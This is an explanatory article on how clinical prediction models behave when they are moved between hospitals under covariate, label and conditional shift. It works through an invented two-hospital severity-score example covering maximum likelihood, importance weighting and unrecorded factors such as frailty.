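# Covariate shift and the transfer of medical prediction models between hospitals

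## Prediction models, hospitals and the ways their patients can differ

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of a medical outcome. Diagnostic models estimate whether the patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later. For instance, EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, and QRISK3 estimates a person's risk of developing ischaemic disease of the heart or brain over the next ten years. Doctors use QRISK3 to decide on preventive treatment (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*).

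Researchers publish thousands of medical prediction models a year, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of such models. Each model learns from past patients with known outcomes at one hospital, called the source hospital. The target hospital, where doctors will use the model, may treat rather different patients. Covariate shift is one version of this mismatch, in which the mix of patients changes but patients with the same recorded features have the same risk in both hospitals.

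### One distribution, split two ways

X denotes the recorded features (age, blood pressure, laboratory results, perhaps a whole X-ray image), and Y denotes the outcome, which is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. The model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome among patients whose record is X. This probability is an average over the group, and patients with identical records may have quite different risks because of factors missing from the record.

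A full statistical description of a hospital's patients is the joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of record and outcome. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first split, a patient's record is drawn from the hospital's mix of records, P(X), and the patient then has the outcome with the probability for that record, P(Y|X). The second split starts with the outcome. A share P(Y) of patients have it, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of records among patients with it and among those without it. Both splits hold at every hospital. They are useful because each suggests a way in which two hospitals could differ in one factor and share the other.

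**Covariate shift** means that P(X) differs between source and target while P(Y|X) stays the same. Clinicians call the composition of a hospital's patients its case mix, so Elayan and colleagues call covariate shift "case-mix shift". Suppose a model trained on mostly young patients is used at a hospital with many old ones. This is covariate shift if X includes age and a 75-year-old with given test results runs the same risk at both hospitals. If X leaves out age, the same difference between the hospitals becomes a difference in P(Y|X), because an unremarkable set of test results at the second hospital belongs, on average, to an older and frailer person.

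**Label shift** means that P(Y) differs while P(X|Y) stays the same. An infection may be twice as common in one hospital's district as in another's and yet produce the same fevers and the same blood counts in those who catch it. The risk attached to a given record then does change, since a fever is more likely to mean the infection where the infection is common. But it changes in an orderly way. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the outcome by one and the same factor for every patient:

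target odds given X = source odds given X × (overall odds at target / overall odds at source)

Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that under label shift, anyone who knows the outcome rate in the target population can correct the predictions without training a new model. They add that label shift often arises because researchers include extra cases of a rare disease to balance their training data.

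**Conditional shift**, also called concept shift, means that P(Y|X) differs between hospitals, so that patients with the same record have different risks. (Label shift also changes P(Y|X), but in a way that a single number describes.) *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented case. A model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, works well where it was developed and badly at another hospital. Investigators see that the input data differ and try importance weighting, which weights each training patient by how much more common that kind of patient is at the target hospital. It barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. Calibrating the measurements solves the problem. Reweighting could not have worked, because it corrects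 a difference in P(X), and here the same X meant different things at the two hospitals.

### Real differences come mixed

Butler and colleagues think that in healthcare, several components usually shift at once. A hospital with older patients will often also have more disease, different machines and different treatment habits. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a system used at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam, where 27.9% of the films were abnormal, against 48.4% in the training set. The training films came from two kinds of X-ray equipment and the hospital's from only one. The radiologists on site, whose readings served as the truth, may also have had clinical information beyond the image. The outcome rate, the inputs and possibly the meaning of "abnormal" had all changed, so any of them could have caused a fall in accuracy.

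It is also hard to tell afterwards which shift has occurred. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a new scanner can change the spread of a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in the disease rate. A remedy for one does not work for the other. Adjusting the outputs to a new disease rate, for example, assumes that nothing else has changed.

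An example of one kind of shift can also involve another. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, illustrate a change in P(Y) with a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The model was developed in specialist care. In general practice, where fewer patients have clots, it detected a smaller share of the patients with clots and correctly ruled out clots in a smaller share of those without them. At a fixed threshold, both shares depend only on P(X|Y), so a change in the outcome rate alone would not have affected them. The patients with clots must have looked different too, as one would expect if general practitioners refer the obvious cases to specialists.

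### The words vary more than the mathematics

Researchers do not agree on these names. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) traces an attempt to standardise them back to 2012 and reports that new terms have kept appearing since. Some of the disagreement is harmless, as when label shift goes by "prior probability shift", "target shift" or "prevalence shift". Some of it is not:

- Wan and colleagues drop the condition that P(Y|X) stays the same, and call any difference in P(X) covariate shift. Under that definition the reassuring theory about covariate shift no longer applies.
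- "Conditional shift" means a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) held fixed in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020). Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, pair the term with a change in how a disease shows itself in the body.
- *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* offers as its example of concept drift the move towards higher-risk admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic. On its face that is a change in the mix of patients.

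Differences between scanners are the most confusing case because papers classify them differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts them as covariate shift, Butler and colleagues use imaging equipment as their example of a change in P(X|Y), and Castro and colleagues give them a separate class, "acquisition shift". If a new machine brightens every image, an image of a given brightness now comes from a different sort of patient than before, so P(Y|X) has probably changed. In that case, the difference is not covariate shift under the strict definition. It is safest to ignore the label and check which distribution a paper holds fixed.

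"Population bias" refers to a mismatch between the people in the training data and the people the model will serve. It is a cause of shift rather than a fourth type, and it can produce any of the types above, depending on how people got into the data. If the chance of entering the data depends only on the recorded features, the result is covariate shift. If it depends only on the outcome, the result is label shift. Population bias is also different from "population shift", which is roughly Castro and colleagues' name for covariate shift.

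Dockès and colleagues use a simulated example to show that a small change in how a biased sample is selected can make the bias harmful. The task is to estimate a tumour's volume from a CT image, which depends on both the tumour and the dose of contrast agent the patient received. If the researchers discard noisy images, they select on the image (X) alone, and the relation between image and tumour volume stays the same. If patients with a low dose tend to drop out instead, the relation changes. Nearly everyone left had a high dose, so a strong signal in the training data goes with a smaller tumour than it would among patients in general, and the model learns the wrong relation.

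Referral can cause a similar problem. Wan and colleagues mention their own work on sleep apnoea, in which they compared the general population with patients referred to sleep clinics. They could match people from the general population to the clinic patients on every measured characteristic, but prediction still did not perform equally well, because nobody had measured everything that leads a doctor to refer a patient.

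### What it means for a model to be right

Before training, the modeller chooses a family of possible functions, and training picks one of them. A model is **correctly specified** if the family contains the true P(Y|X) of the source hospital, and **misspecified** otherwise. For example, a straight line is misspecified when the true relation is a curve. Dockès and colleagues call such a model "over-constrained" and note that it may fit well only in some regions of the data. A correctly specified model can still be inaccurate if it was trained on too few patients. It also does not need to include everything that affects the outcome, because it estimates only the risk given what the hospital recorded.

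The fitted model's performance is a separate question with its own measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends judging discrimination and calibration separately, because overall scores combine the two and are often less informative.

**Discrimination** is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would not change it.

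**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients given a 40% risk, about 40% should have the outcome. A model that halved every risk would be badly calibrated, and a doctor who treats everyone above some risk threshold would then treat too few patients. A model that gives every patient the hospital's average risk is calibrated in a limited sense, but it cannot rank patients by risk.

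Many hospital systems raise an alert when a patient's predicted risk passes a threshold. The **positive predictive value**, or PPV, is the share of alerts raised for patients who have the condition. If 30 of 100 alerts are for such patients, the PPV is 30%. All these measures are averages over a particular group of patients, so they can change when the group changes, even if each patient's predicted risk is still correct.

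The AUROC also indicates how much patient records differ between real hospitals. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, used intensive-care records from American hospitals to train classifiers to predict which of two hospitals a patient had been in. The classifiers' AUROC averaged 0.94, whereas it would have been about 0.5 if the hospitals' records had been indistinguishable. Tuwani and Beam call this covariate shift, but the result shows only that P(X) differs. Covariate shift also requires P(Y|X) to be the same, which no comparison of inputs alone can establish. Some of the difference in P(X) may come from how the hospitals measure and chart.

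### Two hospitals and one score

An invented example can show what follows when that condition holds. A severity score takes the levels 0, 1 and 2. Hospital A trained a model on its own patients, and hospital B wants to use it.

| Severity level | True risk at both hospitals | Share of A's patients | Share of B's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 50% |

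The average risk at each hospital is the risk at each level weighted by the share of patients there:

A: 0.60 × 10% + 0.30 × 15% + 0.10 × 40% = 14.5%

B: 0.20 × 10% + 0.30 × 15% + 0.50 × 40% = 26.5%

The outcome is nearly twice as common at B, but patients at any given level have the same risk at both hospitals, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this type "mixed" because P(Y) changes along with P(X), and uses "pure" for cases where the changes in the patient mix cancel out and the outcome rate stays the same.

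The higher outcome rate here does not come from label shift, which would change the risk at every level. Another hospital could reach the same average risk of 26.5% by label shift from A. Its overall odds of the outcome would be about 2.13 times A's, so by Bayes' rule the odds at every level would also be multiplied by 2.13, and the true risks would be roughly 19%, 27% and 59%. Its patients would divide about 57/30/13 across the levels, a mix similar to A's. Two hospitals can therefore have the same outcome rate but need quite different predictions, and in this example A's risks are wrong for the hospital whose patient mix is closer to A's.

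In this example, a model that learns a separate risk for each level is correctly specified, because it can represent the true risks of 10%, 15% and 40%. A model that assumes each extra level adds the same amount of risk is misspecified, because the true risk rises by 5 percentage points and then by 25.

Suppose B has no outcome data of its own to check the model's predictions against, but knows that half its patients are at level 2, compared with one in ten at A. Can B trust the risks the model learned at A?

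## Why covariate shift alone does not spoil a correctly specified model

Hospital B can trust the model's predictions if the model has the right form and hospital A treated enough patients at every level. The best prediction for a patient at level 2 depends on what happens to patients at level 2, not on how many other patients the hospital has or how ill they are.

### The argument, one level at a time

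Suppose a patient's true risk is p and the model predicts q. The **log loss** scores that prediction afterwards: it is −log q if the outcome occurred and −log(1 − q) if it did not. A confident mistake costs a lot. Predicting 1% for a patient who then has the outcome costs 4.6, while predicting 40% for the same patient costs 0.9. Over many patients with true risk p, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

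Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p, so the true risk is the prediction with the lowest expected loss. At level 2, where the true risk is 40%, the average loss per patient is 0.673 for a prediction of 40%, 0.696 for 30% and 0.693 for 50%. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning, write the excess over the minimum loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

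A hospital's expected loss adds up the losses at the three levels, each multiplied by the share of patients there. If L0, L1 and L2 are the losses at the levels, then

A: 0.60 × L0 + 0.30 × L1 + 0.10 × L2

B: 0.20 × L0 + 0.30 × L1 + 0.50 × L2

The true risks minimize each of L0, L1 and L2. Since a share of patients is never negative, the true risks also minimize both sums, and would do so with any other shares. Real records take far more than three values, which makes the sum longer but does not change the argument.

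Predicting the true risks gives the lowest expected loss possible for a model that uses only the severity score. This minimum is higher at B (0.528) than at A (0.389) because B has more patients at level 2, whose outcomes are the least certain. Theorists therefore judge a model by its **excess risk**, which is its expected loss at the target minus the lowest expected loss that any model in the family could achieve there.

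**Maximum likelihood**, the standard training method, picks the function in the family that gives the observed outcomes the highest probability. This is also the function with the lowest average log loss on the training patients. As the number of patients at A grows, that average approaches A's expected loss, which the true P(Y|X) minimises. If the family contains the true function, the fit converges to it. For a model with a separate rate at each level, the estimate for level 2 is the share of A's level-2 patients who had the outcome.

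A's patient mix affects training because it determines how much each level counts in the average. But a correctly specified model can be accurate at every level at once, so training never has to trade accuracy at one level for accuracy at another. A misspecified model does require such trade-offs, and they depend heavily on which patients are common.

### What the argument needs

The argument holds only if P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, because the two sums it compares must contain the same L0, L1 and L2. If patients at level 2 had a 40% risk at A and a 55% risk at B, the function that minimised one sum would not minimise the other.

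The model must also have the right form, a condition that summaries of the theory sometimes omit. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) write in the abstract of *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* that under covariate shift maximum likelihood "is known to lose its consistency", meaning that the fit no longer approaches the best one as data accumulate. This is true of misspecified models, but a reader who takes the sentence at face value would conclude that every transferred model needs correcting.

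The two hospitals' populations must also overlap, meaning that every kind of patient at the target must occur at the source. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart failure from sex and other features, but whose training data include only men. Reweighting those data cannot make them represent a population that includes women. Similarly, if A had never admitted a patient at level 2, a model with one rate per level would have no rate for half of B's patients.

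A model that assumes a relation between the levels could still make a prediction at level 2, for instance by extending a straight line through the risks at levels 0 and 1. This is legitimate if the true relation is linear across all levels. Here the line would predict a risk of 20% when the true risk is 40%, and nothing in A's data would reveal the error. So a parametric form can substitute for overlap only when there is some reason, from outside the data, to believe that it holds where there are no patients.

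Finally, A needs enough patients at the levels that are common at B. Suppose A supplies 1,000 patients. About 600 are at level 0, where the standard error of the estimated risk is 1.2 percentage points. Only about 100 are at level 2, where the standard error is 4.9 points. This imprecision matters little at A, where one patient in ten is at level 2, but it matters more at B, where half are.

### How many patients the shift costs

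In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) studied how to weight training patients so that the fitted model predicts best in the population of interest. He showed that if the model is correctly specified, equal weights, which give ordinary maximum likelihood, are best as the sample grows without limit. This result does not settle what happens in finite samples, and it compares maximum likelihood only with other weighted versions of itself.

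Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, took up both. They prove that, once the source sample is large enough, the excess risk of maximum likelihood at the target is, with high probability, at most of the order of

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here n is the number of source patients. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, with one row and one column per parameter of the model. They measure how steeply the expected log loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values, averaging over the source's patients for I_S and over the target's for I_T. A steep rise at the source lets the data pin the parameters down, so the inverse I_S⁻¹ describes how uncertain the estimates are. I_T describes how much that uncertainty matters for predictions at the target. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the product.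 (The full bound also has a constant and a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters.)

In the two-hospital example with one free rate per level, both matrices are diagonal. The entry for a level with true risk p is the share of patients there divided by p(1 − p). The p(1 − p) cancels in the product and leaves the ratio of the shares:

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) = 0.20/0.60 + 0.30/0.30 + 0.50/0.10 = 1/3 + 1 + 5 = 6.33

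Without any shift, each ratio would be 1 and the trace would be 3, the number of parameters. The shift multiplies the trace by about 2.1, so about 2,100 patients from A are needed to fit the model as well for B as 1,000 of B's own patients would. With 1,000 patients from A, the expected excess risk is approximately half the trace divided by n, or 0.0032, by the usual large-sample approximation. That is small compared with the loss of 0.528 at B that would remain even if the model predicted the true risks.

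The trace also grows as overlap shrinks. If only 1% of A's patients were at level 2, the level 2 term alone would be 50, and if none were, it would be infinite.

Ge and colleagues work through a linear regression in which the source and target patients can differ considerably. The source features are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the target, the means have moved by a vector α and the standard deviation is σ. The trace is then ‖α‖² + σ²d, where d is the number of features. With ten features, no change in spread and a total move of five standard deviations, the trace is 35 instead of 10. Hardly any source patients look like target patients at that distance, yet 3.5 times as much data makes up for the shift. The result is this optimistic because the example assumes that the relation is linear everywhere.

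In their logistic regression example, the target patients differ from the source patients only in a direction unrelated to the outcome, as if B's patients were much taller and height did not affect the risk. If they differ by r standard deviations, the trace is still roughly d + r² rather than d, because the estimated effect of height is never exactly zero in a finite sample. The taller the patients, the more that small error distorts their predictions.

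Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order as the bound for maximum likelihood. For any method, even one that uses complete knowledge of the target's patient mix, there are true parameter values for which the expected excess risk is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n), once n is large enough. So if the model is correctly specified, knowing that half of B's patients are at level 2 does not help much with learning their risks.

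The upper and lower bounds match only up to a constant, so they do not rule out a method that needs, say, half as many patients. That would be a considerable improvement for a hospital with 1,000 records. The guarantee can also require a very large sample. For logistic regression, the threshold is of the order of d⁴(1 + r⁶), or 7.3 million patients with ten features and r = 3, before counting constants. Ge and colleagues admit that this threshold may be loose, since their general proof is not tailored to logistic regression. The theorem is better evidence about how the error depends on the shift than about whether a particular hospital has enough data.

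### A straight line where the truth bends

Now suppose A fits a straight line by least squares, which minimises the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. No line can match the true risks at all three levels. The problem comes from using a straight line rather than from the choice of loss, because expected squared error, like expected log loss, is lowest when the prediction equals the true risk.

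Because 60% of A's patients are at level 0, the line fitted at A fits well at that level and badly at level 2. It predicts risks of 8.7%, 20.3% and 32.0% at levels 0, 1 and 2. These predictions average 14.5% at A, which equals the true rate, so checking the overall outcome rate there would not reveal the poor fit. At B they average 23.8%, but the true rate is 26.5%. Risk at each level is the same at both hospitals, so this gap comes entirely from the combination of the wrong model form and a different patient mix.

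More patients from A would not help, since they would only estimate the same wrong line more precisely. Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified cases of this kind, plain maximum likelihood never reaches the best available model for the target, while a weighted version does.

The weights come from rewriting B's expected loss as an average over A's patients. With L(x) for the expected loss among patients with record x,

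loss at B = Σ P_B(x) L(x) = Σ P_A(x) × [P_B(x) / P_A(x)] × L(x)

The ratio in brackets is the **importance weight**. Weighting each of A's patients by it makes their average loss an estimate of B's. Feng and Tian derive it from the ratio of the full joint distributions, P_B(x,y)/P_A(x,y), in which P(Y|X) cancels because covariate shift assumes it is the same at both hospitals. If P(Y|X) differed, the correct weight would contain a second ratio, which nobody could calculate without outcomes from B. Under covariate shift, B has to supply only its patients' records. The formula also divides by P_A(x), so it fails for any kind of patient that A never sees.

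In the example, the weights are 0.20/0.60 = 1/3 at level 0, 1 at level 1 and 5 at level 2. Refitting the line with these weights gives the following predictions.

| | True risk | Line fitted at A | Line fitted at A with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 10% | 8.7% | 5.1% |
| Level 1 | 15% | 20.3% | 21.6% |
| Level 2 | 40% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Average at B | 26.5% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| Mean squared error at B | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0020 |
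| Mean squared error at A | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0028 |

The errors in the table compare predictions with true risks, not with individual outcomes. Weighting halves the error at B and gets the average right. It moves the line closer to the true risk at level 2, where half of B's patients are, but further from it at the other two levels. A level-0 patient at B now gets a prediction of 5.1%, about half the true risk, and the unweighted prediction was closer. The weighted line is also less accurate for A. Because the weighted model is still a straight line, its predictions are still wrong for particular patients.

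The same weights do not change the fitted rates in the model with one free rate per level. Every patient at level 2 has a weight of 5, so the weighted share of these patients with the outcome equals the unweighted share.

### The price of the weights

Weighting makes the fit depend heavily on a few patients. If outcomes vary equally at every level, a weighted average of n patients is as precise as an ordinary average of

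(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

patients, a quantity known as the **effective sample size**. Take A's 1,000 patients again. The weights add up to 600 × 1/3 + 300 × 1 + 100 × 5 = 1,000. The squared weights add up to 600 × 1/9 + 300 × 1 + 100 × 25 = 2,867. The effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,867, or about 349. Of that 2,867, the 100 patients at level 2 contribute 2,500.

Whether weighting improves predictions at B depends on how wrong the model is and how much data there is. At 1,000 patients the weighted line predicts clearly better at B, even with its extra noise. A large-sample calculation for this example suggests that the two lines perform equally well at roughly 200 patients. Below that, the weights add more error through noise than they remove by reducing bias, so the unweighted line does better on average. Shimodaira showed that this pattern is general. For a misspecified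 model, the importance weights are the best choice when data are unlimited, but at moderate sample sizes the best weights lie somewhere between those and equal weights. He proposed choosing them with an information criterion, which estimates each candidate's expected loss from the data.

If the true risks had lain on a straight line, weighting would have added noise without any benefit. With equal variation in outcomes at each level, the trace for the unweighted line would be about 3.8 and the corresponding quantity for the weighted line about 5.1, so the weighted fit would need about 35% more patients to predict equally well at B. Ge and colleagues prove that the weighted quantity is never smaller than the unweighted one when the model is correctly specified.

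Ge and colleagues' bound for weighted fits of misspecified models has the form Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹)/n. H_w is the curvature of the target's loss around the best-fitting parameters, and G_w measures the noise in the weighted fit. G_w contains the squares of the weights, so a weight of 5 multiplies a patient's contribution by 25. The bound also requires that no weight exceed a fixed maximum, a condition that plain maximum likelihood did not need. The case for weighting here is weaker than the case for maximum likelihood under correct specification, because the matching lower bound is proved only for patient mixes and model families they call "meticulously chosen". In an ordinary misspecified problem, a third method might beat both weighting and maximum likelihood.

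In practice the weights are also uncertain, because someone has to estimate them from two sets of records. Feng and Tian show that the average error in the estimated weights adds directly to their bound on the target loss. With three severity levels, the weights can be estimated by counting the records at each level, but estimating them for fifty laboratory values is a separate statistical problem.

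### Are large models close enough to correct?

Few people would claim that a straight line describes clinical risk exactly. But Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is becoming the relevant case, because modern models have enough parameters to represent almost any relation and are therefore "approximately" well-specified. They do not test this claim, and their theorem does not cover approximate specification, because it assumes that the model family contains the true function.

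If a model is only approximately correct, its mean squared error at the target can exceed its error at the source by a factor of up to the largest importance weight. In the example, the straight line's error of 0.0016 at A could have grown as much as fivefold at B, but it grew about 2.6-fold. A model may look approximately correct at the source because it is badly wrong only about patients who are rare there, and those patients may be common at the target.

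A second difficulty is that larger, more flexible models can come closer to the truth but are less likely to meet the theorem's other conditions. Without any shift, the trace equals the number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would need data from well over a million patients for the bound to be informative. The proof also assumes that the data determine a single best set of parameters, whereas large networks usually have many sets that fit equally well. Ge and colleagues list removing these assumptions as future work.

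Theory for flexible models comes mostly from kernel ridge regression, which predicts a patient's outcome from those of similar training patients, with a penalty that keeps the fitted function smooth. A formula called the kernel defines similarity and determines how flexible the model is. As Ge and colleagues report, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright proved in 2023 that unweighted fitting without a suitable penalty can be suboptimal under covariate shift, even when the model family contains the true function. With a well-chosen penalty, unweighted fitting is optimal in the worst case, as long as the importance weights have an upper limit. If they have no upper limit but their squares have a finite average, a version with truncated weights is optimal. For flexible models, then, whether to weight depends on the penalty and the degree of overlap as well as on correct specification.

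Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that when the true function lies outside the model family, unweighted kernel ridge regression converges to the best approximation for the source's patients, and the weighted version to the best approximation for the target's. The two lines in the table above are a small example of this. When the family contains the true function, the fit converges to it with or without the weights.

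A flexible model can be misspecified too, for example if it allows only smooth functions and the true risk jumps at some threshold. But Gogolashvili and colleagues assume that the model family contains a best approximation to the true risk function. For the most flexible kernels, which can come arbitrarily close to any function, this holds only if the family contains the true function itself. Their result for misspecified models therefore applies to those with a restricted form, such as polynomials or models that add up separate effects of each feature.

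They also find that weak overlap slows learning. For a family with a fixed number of dimensions, their bound on the typical prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the weights have an upper limit, so halving the bound takes four times as many patients. Without that limit, the bound may shrink only in proportion to n^(−1/4), in which case halving it takes sixteen times as many. Capping the largest weights can improve the rate but introduces some bias.

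For neural networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting the training cases affected a deep network early in training, but the effect faded once the network separated the positive cases from the negative ones. This fits the idea that a model that can fit every training example does not have to accept errors on some to reduce errors on others. It does not show that such a network predicts accurately for patients unlike those in its training data.

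Dockès and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a person smokes, using data from 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They tested the models on 9,000 others with a different age distribution. One model was linear. The other used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can represent complicated relations. Gradient boosting did better with and without the age shift. Weighting helped the linear model and harmed gradient boosting, as one would expect if the boosted model was already close to the right form and the weights only added noise.

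Both models still predicted worse when trained on participants from a different age group. Part of the loss may come from a shortage of older people in the younger training sample, which the theory allows for. Smoking may also relate differently to the recorded measurements in different generations, in which case P(Y|X) changed and the shift was not covariate shift.

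## How a correctly specified model can still be wrong at a new hospital

Hospital A's model is correctly specified because it can represent the risk of A's patients at each level of severity, the one feature that A records. Different features would give a different P(Y|X) to match, and the same features may go with different risks at another hospital. A model can therefore be exactly right for every severity level at A and still be wrong at B.

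People use "well-specified" in two ways, which hides the fact that a correctly specified model can still be wrong at a new hospital. Ge and colleagues call large models approximately well-specified, meaning that such models can fit the risks at the source. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, cite the same theory but think that real settings rarely meet its conditions, because unrecorded factors differ between places. They mean that patients with the same recorded data may have different risks at the source and the target, whatever the size of the model.

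Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) recount in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and that it failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall then compared three sites and attributed similar failures to differences in the conditional probabilities.

### A cause that nobody recorded

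Suppose A's severity score leaves out frailty, the loss of physical reserve that makes some patients, mostly old ones, recover badly from illness. At level 1, frail patients have a 30% risk of the outcome and other patients have a 10% risk, whichever hospital they are in. Write u for frailty and e for the hospital. To find the risk of all patients at hospital e with record X, split them by u and weight each group's risk by its share:

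P_e(Y|X) = Σ_u P(Y|X,u) P_e(u|X)

P(Y|X,u) has no subscript because a frail patient at level 1 runs the same risk at both hospitals. Only the shares, P_e(u|X), depend on the hospital. If 25% of A's level-1 patients are frail and 60% of B's are, then

A: 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%

B: 0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 10% = 22%

The model's predicted risk of 15% is correct at hospital A but 7 percentage points too low at hospital B. Among patients with the same record, the error equals the difference in risk between those with and without the unrecorded factor (30% − 10%) multiplied by the difference in the factor's share between the hospitals (0.60 − 0.25). An unrecorded factor therefore causes this error only if it affects these patients' risk and its share among them differs between the hospitals.

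Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) derive the general version for two hospitals in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* and point out that the error remains however much data comes from the source hospital. Importance weights do not help either, because frail and robust patients at level 1 have the same record and so get the same weight.

Frailty rates vary between hospitals. The review *Prevalence and outcomes of frailty in unplanned hospital admissions* reports that the median share of frail patients among older emergency admissions was around 40%. The share varied widely between studies, and differences in average age, setting and the method of measuring frailty did not explain the variation.

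It is less clear how much frailty adds to the risk at a given severity. Munro, Hayden and Sarkar (2020), in an abstract for the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, reported that 30% of frail patients in one British intensive care unit died in hospital, against 9.5% of the others. Those figures are close to the invented ones, but they are not adjusted for severity. *The Clinical Frailty Scale for mortality prediction* pooled 23,989 intensive-care patients from 12 studies. Once age, sex and severity were adjusted for, the link between frailty and death disappeared in patients of all ages taken together, but among those aged 65 and over, the hazard of death was still about 1.35 times as high for frail patients. That ratio would turn a 10% risk into about 13%, and the error at B would then be about 1 point instead of 7. A single missing variable may therefore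 cause little error, but hospital records leave out many variables.

According to Reddy and colleagues, a hidden factor that affects the outcome only through the recorded features produces covariate shift, and one that affects the features only through the outcome produces label shift. A factor that influences both directly, as frailty probably does, can change P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all at once.

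The model may even get the direction of a relationship wrong. Reddy and colleagues simulated several environments in which Y rose with X within each one, but the average of a hidden factor differed between them. A linear regression on X alone gave a negative slope. Adding summaries of each environment's X, such as its mean and quantiles, to the regression corrected the direction. Adding a recorded variable related to the hidden factor improved the predictions further. If the hidden factor is frailty, that variable might be whether the patient came from a care home.

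### The outcome becomes more common

Label shift multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by the same factor, and Bayes' rule shows why. The probabilities of having the outcome and of not having it at hospital e are

P_e(Y=1|X) = P(X|Y=1) P_e(Y=1) / P_e(X)

P_e(Y=0|X) = P(X|Y=0) P_e(Y=0) / P_e(X)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P_e(X). Taking logarithms then gives

log odds of Y given X = log [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] + log [P_e(Y=1) / P_e(Y=0)]

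The term containing X measures how typical the record is of patients with the outcome, and it is the same at both hospitals. Moving from source to target therefore adds the same constant, the change in the overall log odds, to every patient's log odds. In a logistic regression, only the intercept has to change.

Suppose the outcome rate is 5% at the source and 20% at the target. The overall odds rise from 1/19 to 1/4, a factor of 4.75, so the constant is log 4.75, or 1.56. A patient whose correct risk at the source is 30% has odds of 0.43. A patient with the same record at the target has odds of 2.04, which is a risk of 67%, but the uncorrected model would still predict 30%.

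If nobody knows the target's outcome rate, label shift makes it possible to estimate the rate from the target's features alone. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Lipton and colleagues, which is easy to follow with three severity levels. At A, 27.6% of patients with the outcome are at level 2, and so are 7.0% of those without it. Suppose a third hospital, C, has 12.5% of its patients at level 2. Under label shift C's two groups of patients divide across the levels as A's do, so C's outcome rate π must satisfy

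0.276π + 0.070(1 − π) = 0.125

The solution is about 27%, which is also the outcome rate in the earlier example of label shift from A. C's corrected risks are therefore the same as in that example, including 59% at level 2.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues apply the same idea to hidden groups. If the hospitals differ only in the overall share of each group u, the risk at B is proportional to

Σ_u P(Y|X,u) P_A(u|X) × [P_B(u) / P_A(u)]

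If A recorded frailty, B can estimate the ratios in brackets from its own patients' features, even if B did not record frailty. If A did not record it either, the risk at B is still recoverable in theory, but A also needs a proxy for the group, such as the patient's region as a stand-in for income, and a set of "concepts", such as doctors' summaries, through which the features relate to the outcome. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows that data from several source hospitals can replace the concepts. All of these guarantees depend on a causal diagram that cannot be fully verified from the data.

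### The same patient, a different record

In a hospital database, X depends not only on the patient, as we have assumed so far, but also on how staff measured, coded and stored the information.

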